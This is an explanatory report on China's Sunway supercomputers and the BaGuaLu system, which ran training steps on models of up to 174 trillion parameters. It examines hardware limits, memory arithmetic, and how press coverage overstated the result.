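# Sunway supercomputers and the training of very large AI models on Chinese-made processors

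## What are the Sunway supercomputers, and what does training a large model ask of them?

Sunway (神威, Shenwei) is a line of Chinese supercomputers that run on processors designed in China. A state laboratory, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), develops them. The best known, Sunway TaihuLight, topped the public ranking of the world's fastest computers from 2016 until 2018. Its successor, which this report calls the New Sunway, began to appear in research papers in 2021. It is also known as OceanLight, OceanLite or the New Generation Sunway Supercomputer. It is an exascale machine, meaning it can do more than 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part.

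Scientists use both machines mostly to run simulations in areas such as fluid flow, combustion and quantum physics. In 2022, however, a team from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported BaGuaLu, a system that ran training steps on AI models of up to 174 trillion parameters across 96,000 of the New Sunway's processors. The result matters outside supercomputing because most proposals for an international limit on AI training count the FLOP used to train a model, and enforcing such a limit depends on knowing where the large computers are and what they can do.

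### From TaihuLight to the New Sunway

The Sunway line began with BlueLight, which went into service in Jinan in 2011. It ran at 796 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 floating-point operations per second) and used a 16-core chip, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*. TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a huge dense system of linear equations. TaihuLight, at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, entered the ranking in first place in 2016. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) listed it at 93 petaFLOP/s (10^15) on Linpack, with a theoretical peak of about 125 petaFLOP/s. It had 40,960 nodes, each with one 260-core SW26010 processor, for a total of 10.6 million cores. TaihuLight led four lists in a row, the last in November 2017, before the American machine Summit overtook it. The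 next computer in China to lead the ranking was LineShine, in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026).

In an early test of neural networks on TaihuLight, Fang, Li and colleagues (2019, *swCaffe*) rewrote Caffe, then a popular training program, for the SW26010 and trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on up to 1,024 nodes. Depending on the network, a single processor ran at 23 to 119 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's K40m, a graphics processor released in 2013. Two features of the SW26010 held it back. It had no native arithmetic for 32-bit numbers, the usual format for neural networks then, so it handled them no faster than 64-bit ones. Its memory was also slow relative to its compute cores, which could do 26.5 FLOP in the time it took to fetch one byte, against about 15 on the K40m. The next chip eased the arithmetic problem, but its memory was even slower relative to its compute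 cores.

### The SW26010-Pro processor

Each node of the New Sunway has one SW26010-Pro, a processor with 390 cores. *TensorMD* (2023) describes the same design but calls it the *SW39000*. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) compares the SW26010-Pro with its predecessor. The table adds core counts and memory sizes from other papers on the two machines.

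| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro (New Sunway) |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| Cores | 260 | 390 |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 3.1 teraFLOP/s | 14 teraFLOP/s |
| Main memory | 32 GB DDR3 | 96 GB DDR4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 307 GB/s |
| Local memory per compute core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Vector width of a compute core | 256 bits | 512 bits |

A core group is a block of 65 cores with its own 16 GB of main memory. One is a management core, which handles control and communication. The other 64 are compute cores, which are arranged in an 8-by-8 grid and do nearly all the arithmetic.

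Each compute core works from 256 KB of local memory. On an ordinary processor, a cache automatically keeps recently used data close to the core. Sunway programmers mostly do this by hand, writing instructions to copy a block from main memory, compute on it and copy the result back. They can also use 32 or 128 KB of the local memory as an automatic cache. *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021) reports that this considerably speeds up programs with regular memory access, even compared with manual tuning. Compute cores in the same group can also exchange data directly, at more than 800 GB/s according to *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022). The group's link to main memory carries only 51.2 GB/s, so an efficient program fetches a number from main memory once and passes it between cores.

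How fast all this runs depends on precision, the width of the number format. FP64 numbers take 64 bits and carry about 16 significant decimal digits, which most scientific simulation needs. FP32 numbers take 32 bits and carry about seven. AI training mostly uses two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. FP16 carries about three digits and has a largest value of 65,504. BF16 is slightly less accurate but covers the same range as FP32. Narrower numbers take up less memory, and a core can process more of them at once because its vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. A 512-bit row holds eight FP64 numbers or 32 FP16 numbers.

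The peak speed follows directly. There are 384 compute cores, each handling eight FP64 numbers, with a multiplication and an addition for each number in every clock cycle, at the 2.25 GHz listed in *New Sunway*, an independent reference page on the machine:

384 × 8 × 2 × 2.25 × 10^9 ≈ 13.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That matches the 13.824 teraFLOP/s at FP64 which Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, give for one processor. With 32 numbers per row in place of eight, the result is their FP16 figure, 55.3 teraFLOP/s. (The BaGuaLu team's FP64 figure is 14.03, probably because it includes the management cores.)

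The chip's peak FP32 speed is less certain. By the same reasoning it should be 27.6 teraFLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor* gives that figure. Figures from people who program the machine are about half that. The BaGuaLu team put FP32 at 14.03 teraFLOP/s, the same as FP64. Guo and colleagues measured 438.9 petaFLOP/s at FP32 on 98,304 nodes and reported this as 32.3 per cent of peak, which implies a peak of 13.8 teraFLOP/s per node. When they switched the layers of a neural network from FP32 to FP16, those layers ran 4.24 times faster, whereas on a chip with the higher FP32 speed they should have run only about twice as fast. The lower figure is more likely right. If so, switching a training program from FP64 to FP32 does not raise the chip's peak arithmetic speed, but switching to FP16 raises it by a factor of four.

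Memory has not kept pace with computing power. At 55.3 teraFLOP/s and 307.2 GB/s, the processor can perform 180 FLOP for every byte that main memory can deliver. At FP64 the ratio is 45, roughly double that of the SW26010. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used the machine to simulate quantum circuits, describes its memory as "relatively modest" next to its computing power, and *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) says the same of its bandwidth.

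The New Sunway's speed depends heavily on how much a program reuses data. Zhu and colleagues ran HPCG, a benchmark built around sparse equations, which does only about 0.2 FLOP for each byte it moves. They reached 5.91 petaFLOP/s, about 0.4 per cent of the machine's FP64 peak. Their code already used 73 per cent of the available memory bandwidth in single-process tests, so further tuning could not have added much. Liu and colleagues, whose program reuses data heavily, sustained 4.4 exaFLOP/s in a mix of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Some of that gap comes from the number formats, but most of it comes from data reuse. Whether the New Sunway suits AI depends a great deal on which of these two programs a training step resembles.

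### Supernodes and the network between them

The nodes are grouped into supernodes of 256. Inside a supernode, every node can send to any other at full bandwidth. A second layer of switches connects the supernodes, but it has much less capacity. Guo and colleagues give the ratio as 16:3, meaning that 256 nodes share the capacity of 48 links to the second layer. When all of them send data out of the supernode at once, each gets 3/16 of its full bandwidth.

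Engineers call such a network oversubscribed. This design saves many switches and cables, and it often slows simulations only a little, because a node that computes one region of air or water mainly needs data from the nodes that hold the neighbouring regions. According to Fang and colleagues, TaihuLight had the same two-level layout with a ratio of one quarter, so the newer machine has the tighter bottleneck. Traffic to and from storage travels on a separate network.

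### How many processors the machine has

Nobody has officially stated the full size of the New Sunway. The machine is not on the TOP500 list, and papers about work done on it give different figures for its size.

| Source | Nodes | What the number refers to | Supernodes of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu team (2022) | 96,000 | used for AI training | 375 |
| Guo and colleagues | 102,400 | whole machine (98,304 used) | 400 |
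| Liu and colleagues | 107,520 | used in the largest run | 420 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 108,960 | used; the machine has "over" this many | 425.6 |

Other descriptions put the machine at a similar size. *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores* reports nearly 10 petabytes of memory, which at 96 GB per node comes to about 104,000 nodes. *New Sunway* lists two node counts, both slightly above 107,000, and gives the location as "(maybe)" Qingdao. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* assumes 1,024 nodes per cabinet, as in TaihuLight, and gets 105 cabinets from the count of 107,520 nodes. A paper by the designers at NRCPC, *Scalability and efficiency challenges for the exascale supercomputing system* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is of little help because it describes a "small-scale verification system" in Jinan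 that uses the same processor and could grow to exascale.

Some of the disagreement may arise because operators add cabinets, hold nodes back as spares or take them out for repair, and papers report the number of nodes running at the time. The difference also has little effect on peak FP16 speed, which is 5.7 exaFLOP/s with 102,400 nodes and 6.0 exaFLOP/s with 108,960.

The Next Platform has suggested that the machine could be much larger, with as many as 200 cabinets and about 3 exaFLOP/s at FP64. It based this partly on a conference announcement of 5 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, from which it inferred 2.5 exaFLOP/s at FP64. That inference assumes 16-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 64-bit, but on this chip it is four times as fast. *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark with Linear Scalability* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports the announced result on 40 million cores. That is about 102,600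 processors, with a combined FP16 peak of 5.7 exaFLOP/s, so the result can be explained without extra cabinets. Extra cabinets could still exist, but none of these papers reports a run on more than 108,960 nodes.

### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, arranged mostly in matrices. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and out comes a probability for each possible next token. Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions are good. Fang and colleagues write the general problem as finding the parameters θ that minimise

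f(θ) = (1/N) × [f₁(θ) + f₂(θ) + … + f_N(θ)]

where N is the number of training examples and each f_n measures the model's error, or loss, on one of them.

A program does this in many small steps. In the forward pass, it runs a batch of examples through the model layer by layer and stores the intermediate results. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss at the output to the first layer, using the stored results to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. It then updates the model by moving every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch. A full training run repeats these steps many thousands of times.

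The cost in arithmetic is easy to estimate. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one input for each token, and the product goes into a running sum: two FLOP. The backward pass does this twice over, once to carry the gradient back to the layer before and once to get the gradient of the parameter itself, which adds four. The update happens once per batch, so its share per token is tiny. Hence the rule of thumb:

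training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate excludes the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text, and any forward calculations that a program repeats to save memory.

Nearly all of those FLOP are multiplications of large matrices, which suits a machine with slow memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes. Once a core group has fetched it, the forward pass uses it for two FLOP per token in the batch, or about one FLOP per byte for each token. The SW26010-Pro needs 180 FLOP per byte to stay busy at FP16, so a few hundred tokens at a time are enough, and training batches are usually far larger. In this respect training is much more like the quantum simulation than like HPCG. Some parts of a model suit the chip less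 well. It has no dedicated circuits for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which is used in GeLU, a standard component of many language models. Guo and colleagues found that GeLU took about half of their neural network's running time until they replaced it with a lookup table.

Some parts of training need more than 16 bits, though. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 changes nothing, however often the program repeats it. Very small gradients also round to zero. The usual remedy is mixed-precision training, which does the big matrix multiplications in 16 bits and keeps a master copy of the parameters, along with other quantities sensitive to rounding, in 32 bits or more.

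This remedy takes extra memory. In a common arrangement, each parameter needs two bytes for its 16-bit copy, two for its gradient, four for the master copy and eight for two running averages used in the update formula, or 16 bytes altogether. At that rate, the 96 GB of one New Sunway node would hold about six billion parameters, with no room for the intermediate results of the forward pass. A larger model has to be spread across many nodes, which must then exchange data. When several nodes hold copies of the same parameters and work on different examples, they must add up their gradients after every backward pass so that the copies stay identical. Programmers call this pattern, in which all nodes combine their values into one shared result, an all-reduce.

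### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, so doubling the model's size doubles the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model can grow without a proportional increase in computation per token. In some of its layers, many parallel subnetworks, called experts, replace one large block. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and the token goes through only the highest-scoring one or few.

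A layer with 1,000 experts of 100 million parameters each stores 100 billion parameters, but a token that is routed to one expert uses only 100 million of them. The 6-FLOP rule applies to these active parameters, so training the layer takes about 6 × 10^8 FLOP per token, compared with 6 × 10^11 for a dense layer of the same size.

Using experts saves arithmetic but adds network traffic. The experts sit on different nodes, and consecutive tokens may need experts at opposite ends of the machine. In each layer with experts, every node sends some of its tokens to many other nodes and gets the results back, and the backward pass repeats the exchange. This pattern, in which every node sends different data to every other node, is called an all-to-all. It is about the worst traffic pattern for a network that narrows to 3/16 between supernodes.

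Uneven demand for experts also slows training. If the router sends too many tokens to a popular expert, the node that holds it falls behind and the other nodes have to wait. An expert that receives only a few tokens cannot reuse its parameters enough to compensate for slow memory. *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, a Tsinghua account of the 174-trillion-parameter work by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, lists load balancing as one of four main difficulties, along with data storage, precision and the choice of parallel strategy.

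For a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count mainly determines how much memory the machine needs, while the training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

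## Was a model with 174 trillion parameters trained?

The model with 174 trillion parameters was not trained in the usual sense. The BaGuaLu team fitted it into the New Sunway's memory and ran training steps on it, which showed that the software and the machine could handle a model of that size. They did not report training it until it could do anything useful. The only model they showed learning was 90 times smaller, and they showed only 500 steps of its training.

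The team's English wording mostly describes a capability rather than a completed training run. On the project's web page, *BaGuaLu*, Ma and Zhai write that the system "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters and "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. That capability is real, but its significance depends on the kind of model, and the 174-trillion-parameter model was very unusual.

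### A very wide model with three layers

The largest BaGuaLu model is a mixture of experts with only three layers. Inside it, each token takes the form of 4,096 numbers. An expert multiplies these by one matrix to get 73,728 numbers, then by another to get back to 4,096. Its parameter count is therefore

2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 604 million

Each layer has 96,000 experts, as many as there were processors in the run. With three layers, this gives

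604 million × 96,000 × 3 ≈ 173.9 trillion

In each layer, a token passes through only one expert, which has about 604 million parameters, and the attention block, which has about 67 million (four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096). Across three layers, that makes about 2 billion active parameters, not counting the router. In its plainest form, a router that scores 96,000 experts would add another 393 million parameters per layer, bringing the total to about 3.2 billion. Either way, each token uses well under 0.01 per cent of the model's parameters.

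The 14.5-trillion-parameter model has ten layers. If its experts are the same size, it has 2,400 of them in each layer and about 6.7 billion active parameters. The 1.93-trillion-parameter model has about 5.6 billion. The 174-trillion-parameter model, the largest of the three, therefore uses the least arithmetic per token, less than a third as much as the 14.5-trillion-parameter model.

Developers of more recent mixture-of-experts models have chosen a very different balance. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several of these models. The system it describes, a successor to BaGuaLu from the same Tsinghua group, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) instead of Sunway chips.

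| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu, largest | 173.9 trillion | 2.0 billion | 0.001% |
| BaGuaLu, middle | 14.5 trillion | 6.7 billion | 0.05% |
| BaGuaLu, the one shown learning | 1.93 trillion | 5.6 billion | 0.3% |
| BaGuaLu-2, largest | 1.04 trillion | 35 billion | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |

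When the Tsinghua group returned to the problem in 2026, they chose a 32-layer model with 167 times fewer total parameters than the 174-trillion-parameter model, but about 17 times more active ones. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the earlier model, with three layers, could process its input in only three steps. That design seems useful only for testing how many parameters a machine can hold.

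Holding trillions of parameters does not require a supercomputer. In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs in about ten days. They worked at Alibaba, and some of them also worked on BaGuaLu. They first trained a model whose layers all shared one set of parameters, then copied that set into every layer and kept training so that the copies could become different. They stored parameters that did not fit on the GPUs in CPU memory.

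The 512 V100s used in that run could have done at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days, since each has a peak of about 125 teraFLOP/s at FP16. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on roughly 300 billion tokens. The Alibaba model therefore got less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, even though it had 57 times as many parameters.

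### Did the model fit in memory?

The Next Platform could not see how a 174-trillion-parameter model would fit on the machine. It assumed that the 14.5-trillion-parameter model was about the largest that 96,000 nodes could hold in 32-bit numbers. Switching to 16-bit numbers would double that limit to 29 trillion parameters, and expanding the machine to a hypothetical 160 cabinets would raise it to 49.5 trillion. This was still far too low, so the site suggested that the team would need 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

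The starting point was wrong. The 96,000 nodes have 96 GB each, or 9.2 petabytes in all. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model takes up 58 terabytes, which is less than 1 per cent of that. Here is the same sum for the 174-trillion-parameter model:

| What the machine stores | Bytes per parameter | Memory needed | Share of 9.2 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only, 4-bit | 0.5 | 87 terabytes | 0.9% |
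| Parameters only, 16-bit | 2 | 348 terabytes | 4% |
| Mixed-precision training, usual arrangement | 16 | 2.8 petabytes | 30% |
| Parameters, gradients and two running averages, all 64-bit | 32 | 5.6 petabytes | 60% |

Even the wasteful layout in the last row fits in a node's memory. With one expert per layer on each node, a node holds about 1.8 billion expert parameters. These take up 29 GB in the usual mixed-precision setup, which leaves more than two-thirds of the node's memory for the attention blocks, the router and the intermediate results. How the team divided the model depended on its parallel strategy, but the model could fit without 4-bit numbers.

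The memory arithmetic therefore gives no reason to doubt the team's claim. The machine could hold and process a model of this size, as they said.

### Five hundred steps

The only evidence that any BaGuaLu model learned something is one run, in which the team trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model for 500 iterations and reached a loss of 3.46. They used half the machine "due to budgetary concerns". The training data included 17.5 billion tokens of text and 60.5 million images, and came from M6, the Alibaba project behind the 10-trillion-parameter model.

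Language-model losses are normally the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the team followed that convention, a loss of 3.46 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 32 equally likely tokens, since e^3.46 ≈ 32. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly what Lin and colleagues used, starts at about 10.8. So the model had learned something, probably which tokens are common and which tend to follow which.

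That is useful evidence about the software, because a serious mistake in the gradients, or too much rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, would usually stop the loss from falling or make it diverge. It is very weak evidence about later training, and the team published no long run. They also published no loss curve for the 14.5-trillion or 174-trillion-parameter model, no scores on language or image tasks, and no weights (the trained parameters) for others to test.

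The largest model uses the same kind of matrix multiplications as the smaller one, so a program that is correct for the smaller model should remain correct for the largest. But the largest model has too little data for its experts, a problem that 500 steps on a smaller model could not reveal. If the router divided all 17.5 billion text tokens evenly, each of the 96,000 experts in a layer would see about 182,000 tokens in a full pass through the text, and would have 604 million parameters to adjust using them. The images would help a little, roughly doubling the number of tokens if each image supplied 300.

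Giving each expert just one token per parameter would have taken about 58 trillion tokens, over 3,000 times the text the team had. Even with a bigger budget, training for more steps on the same data would probably not have produced a good 174-trillion-parameter model, because most of its parameters would have had almost nothing to learn from.

### What a finished run looks like

Other groups have completed training runs on scientific supercomputers. Aurora, an American exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory, is a good comparison. It has 127,488 GPU tiles (sections of a GPU that programs can treat as separate processors). Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models called Mula there, as they describe in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*. They work at Intel, which made Aurora's GPUs.

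They trained two of the models on a full dataset of 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 tiles. Mula-1B is a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Mula-7B-A1B is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

At 6.3 million tokens per batch, training on 4 trillion tokens takes about 635,000 steps. The Intel team used the first 2,500 to raise the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) to its full value. BaGuaLu's entire published run had a fifth as many steps as this warm-up. The step counts are not perfectly comparable, because the BaGuaLu team may have used much larger batches, but a complete pass through the M6 text would still have covered less than half a per cent as many tokens as a Mula run.

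After training, Vooturi and colleagues tested both models on nine standard benchmarks. The dense model, Mula-1B, averaged 60.3 per cent, and the mixture of experts, Mula-7B-A1B, averaged 67.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, random guessing scores 25 per cent. Mula-1B stayed near that level throughout and finished at 25.9. Mula-7B-A1B finished at 47.3, but it began to improve only at around 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 160,000 steps, so the first 500 steps of either run could not have revealed this difference.

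The Intel team could also check its results against a model of the same design that the Allen Institute for AI had already trained on the same dataset. The institute had released copies of its model saved during training, and Mula-7B-A1B's scores followed that model's closely throughout. This is good evidence that the software on Aurora worked properly. The BaGuaLu team published no comparable evidence.

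Their experts also processed far more data. Mula-7B-A1B sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so with even routing each expert processes about 500 billion tokens, and each has only 6.3 million parameters. The M6 text would have provided only 182,000 tokens per expert for BaGuaLu's largest model, whose experts are about 100 times larger.

The Aurora work also included demonstrations comparable to the 174-trillion-parameter model. The same team ran three larger models, up to 220 billion parameters with 10 billion active, and stopped each at 100 billion tokens because they mainly wanted to show that the software could scale. The largest took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of what the 1.3-billion-parameter model used. Such demonstrations are normal in supercomputing research. The difference is that Vooturi and colleagues state how many tokens each model was trained on, so readers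 can tell the demonstrations from the finished models.

Aurora is one of several examples. *RedPajama* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using the American supercomputer Summit, which required rebuilding PyTorch, the standard training software, from source to suit Summit's processors. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) recounts the training of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss supercomputer. Engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network before the machine could sustain a long run. A 500-step test shows little about how the New Sunway would cope with such problems.

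### How "can train" became "trained"

Some of the confusion began with the researchers. In the Chinese abstract of their 2022 article on the project, Ma and colleagues write that they "trained" (训练了) a model with 174 trillion parameters on a Chinese exascale computer, but in the English abstract, such a model "is proposed".

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-wrote BaGuaLu, used "trained" just as loosely, but he explained what he meant. Craig Smith interviewed him for Eye on AI's *Episode #091*, and Alan D. Thompson reprinted the transcript in January 2022 as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*. Tang said that in June his group had "already trained a 100 trillion parameter model", but that they had stopped before it converged (the point at which more training hardly improves a model) and had only proved that they could train one. Later in the interview he said that they "didn't train the largest one",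 meaning the same model.

This was probably BaGuaLu's largest model or an early version of it, since Tang also said that the group's largest model ran on Sunway. His two statements are consistent if "train" has more than one meaning. To an engineer who builds training systems, a program that computes gradients and updates the parameters is training a model, even if it stops after a minute, but most newspaper readers will assume that training produces a working model.

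The story reached the general press in June 2022, when South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* reported that scientists had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain", a claim that no published test result supports. A line above the article said only that the machine's speed had "made it possible to train" such a model, but the text below stated that the team had used the machine to train it. The article also listed possible uses such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition.

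Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* repeated that story and added mistakes, including crediting the work to NRCPC, which develops the computers, instead of to Tsinghua and its partners. Both outlets also treated BaGuaLu, the name of the training system, as the name of a model, which could easily lead readers to assume that a finished model exists.

The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* correctly reported that the researchers had trained a 1.93-trillion-parameter model in a first test and had shown that their system "enables" the two larger ones. It expected someone to use BaGuaLu later to train the first model with more than 100 trillion parameters. It also said the smaller model was "outperforming" Google's 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, which can only refer to size, because the team published no test that would support a broader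 claim.

### Is it "brain scale"?

The team itself made the comparison with the brain. It put "targeting brain scale pretrained models" in the title of its 2022 paper and wrote that 174 trillion parameters rival the number of synapses in a human brain. Synapses are the junctions that pass signals between neurons.

The comparison is numerically reasonable. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, at about 16 billion neurons and 100 trillion spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives 330 trillion synapses if the cortex takes up about half a litre.

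Another way to estimate the number of synapses is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, then halve the result because each synapse is counted twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* uses this method and stresses how much cell counts vary between people, brain regions and counting techniques. With 16 billion neurons and 30,000 synapses on each, which is near the top of the range for a single cell, the total is 240 trillion. Some estimates for the whole brain are as high as 1,000 trillion. So 174 trillion is within the range for the cortex and may be well below the total for the whole brain.

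But the parameter count is very weak evidence of ability. A synapse is a living structure whose shape and strength change with use, and it is far from clear that one 16-bit number can represent it. More fundamentally, the synapses of an adult brain are the product of years of learning, while the parameters of an almost untrained model are still close to their random starting values. By the same standard, about 350 terabytes of hard disks filled with 174 trillion random 16-bit numbers would also be "brain scale".

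### Did WuDao 2.0 come from a Sunway machine?

If BaGuaLu did not produce a finished model, another project may have done so on the same hardware. The obvious candidate is WuDao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters that handled text and images. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was also a partner in BaGuaLu, announced the model on 1 June 2021. Tang led its development.

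The best evidence for a link is an exchange in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*. Smith asked whether the team was using the Sunway supercomputer, and Tang replied, "Yeah, Sunway. The largest supercomputer, the largest." Tang said they had trained smaller models, of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, on normal hardware, and that part of the project's code was not public because it ran on the supercomputer and would not work on an ordinary computer.

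Reports from 2021 are consistent with this but less specific. In *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, Du (2021) wrote that the researchers had made quick progress by using China's supercomputing clusters, and that a program called FastMoE let them train WuDao on both supercomputers and regular GPUs. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes FastMoE as the foundation for a trillion-parameter model and mentions that it supports GPUs, but does not mention Sunway. In Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, Tang called the program the "cornerstone" of the project and said the only existing alternative depended on Google's chips and software.

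These accounts make it likely that the team trained the 1.75-trillion-parameter model at least partly on a Sunway machine, most probably the New Sunway. They do not establish how much of the training took place there or how long it lasted. Tang's answer is also a little ambiguous, because "the largest" may refer to the 100-trillion-parameter experiment.

It is also unclear how good WuDao 2.0 was. The academy reported strong results for some of the system's component models, such as the image generator CogView. But when Smith asked how the system compared with GPT-3, Tang said they had not tested this because they could not get access to GPT-3.

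The WuDao group opened its smaller models to the public, the kind that Tang said they had trained on normal hardware. He told Smith that the largest model was too expensive to host, so partner companies in China brought hard disks and copied it.

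## How did BaGuaLu spread one model over 96,000 processors?

BaGuaLu gave each processor a share of the experts, a full copy of the rest of the model and its own batch of training examples. Most of the engineering went into working around the New Sunway's slow memory and the low-bandwidth links between its supernodes. Ma and Zhai say the design combined "hardware-specific intra-node optimization", which meant tuning the code inside each node, with "hybrid parallel strategies" for dividing the model and the data among the nodes.

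In each layer with experts, one all-to-all sends the tokens to their experts and another brings the results back. The backward pass repeats both, making four all-to-alls per layer. *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number for its own system, which trains mixture-of-experts models on Frontier, an American exascale supercomputer with AMD GPUs. After the backward pass, an all-reduce combines the gradients, and the optimizer then updates the model's parameters.

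### One process for six core groups

The simplest way to program an SW26010-Pro is to run six separate processes, one for each core group and its 16 GB of memory. This wastes a lot of memory on a large model because every process needs its own copy of the attention layers. If the 14.5-trillion-parameter model's attention blocks are the same size as the largest model's, its ten layers contain about 670 million attention parameters, which take up 10.7 GB at the usual 16 bytes each. That would fill two-thirds of each process's memory, not counting any experts.

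Six times as many processes would also make the all-to-all harder. The number of possible sender-receiver pairs would rise 36-fold, so the same data would travel in much smaller messages, each with a fixed overhead.

BaGuaLu instead runs one process per node. The process drives all six core groups and treats the 96 GB as a single pool, so a node needs only one copy of the attention blocks. However, cores often need data from memory attached to a different core group. That data has to cross the ring network which, according to *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, connects the six groups.

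Reading memory fast enough was therefore a problem. In the team's tests, compute cores first loaded data at 0.24 GB/s, then at 45.3, 169.1 and finally 240.2 GB/s as the access method improved. The second speed is a little below the 51.2 GB/s that one core group can draw from its own memory, and the last is 78 per cent of the whole processor's 307.2 GB/s. Reading all 96 GB once would take nearly seven minutes at the first speed and 0.4 seconds at the last.

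A speed as low as 0.24 GB/s usually means that cores request a few bytes at a time and wait for them to arrive before requesting more. A core that gets 8 bytes every 200 nanoseconds, for example, reads only 0.04 GB/s, however fast the memory is. Requesting large contiguous blocks avoids most of the waiting, but when 64 cores each need their own small piece of a matrix, their requests are naturally small and scattered.

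In each group's 8-by-8 grid of compute cores, BaGuaLu has only the eight on the diagonal read from main memory and pass the data along their rows. Each can read a larger block than a core fetching only for itself, and when several cores in a row need the same numbers, the diagonal core reads them only once. The diagonal has exactly one core in each row and column, which probably also stops the eight streams from competing for the same links inside the grid.

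Passing the data on takes little time, since the links between compute cores are far faster than main memory. *Bridging the Gap* explains that compute cores on the older SW26010 could exchange data only through registers, and only with cores in the same row or column. The newer SW26010-Pro uses remote memory access instead, which has no such restriction.

### Which traffic should stay inside a supernode?

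After the team had managed the processor's own memory, the network was the next bottleneck. Links between supernodes offer only 3/16 of the bandwidth available inside them. The team could not keep all the traffic inside supernodes, so it had to choose which kind to send over these slower links.

The choice arises because the machine usually has room for several copies of each expert. The 14.5-trillion-parameter model has an estimated 2,400 experts per layer, so there would be 40 copies of each if each of the 96,000 nodes held one expert per layer. Placing the copies of an expert in the same supernode keeps the all-reduce of their gradients on fast links, but tokens must travel to other supernodes to reach most experts. If a supernode instead holds many different experts, more tokens can stay within it, but the gradients must travel between supernodes.

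BaGuaLu's method, called MoDa, keeps the all-reduce inside supernodes and sends the all-to-all exchange of tokens across them. According to Yuan and colleagues, DeepSpeed-MoE, a widely used program from Microsoft, keeps the token exchange local instead. That looks like the better option because an all-to-all is poorly suited to a narrow network.

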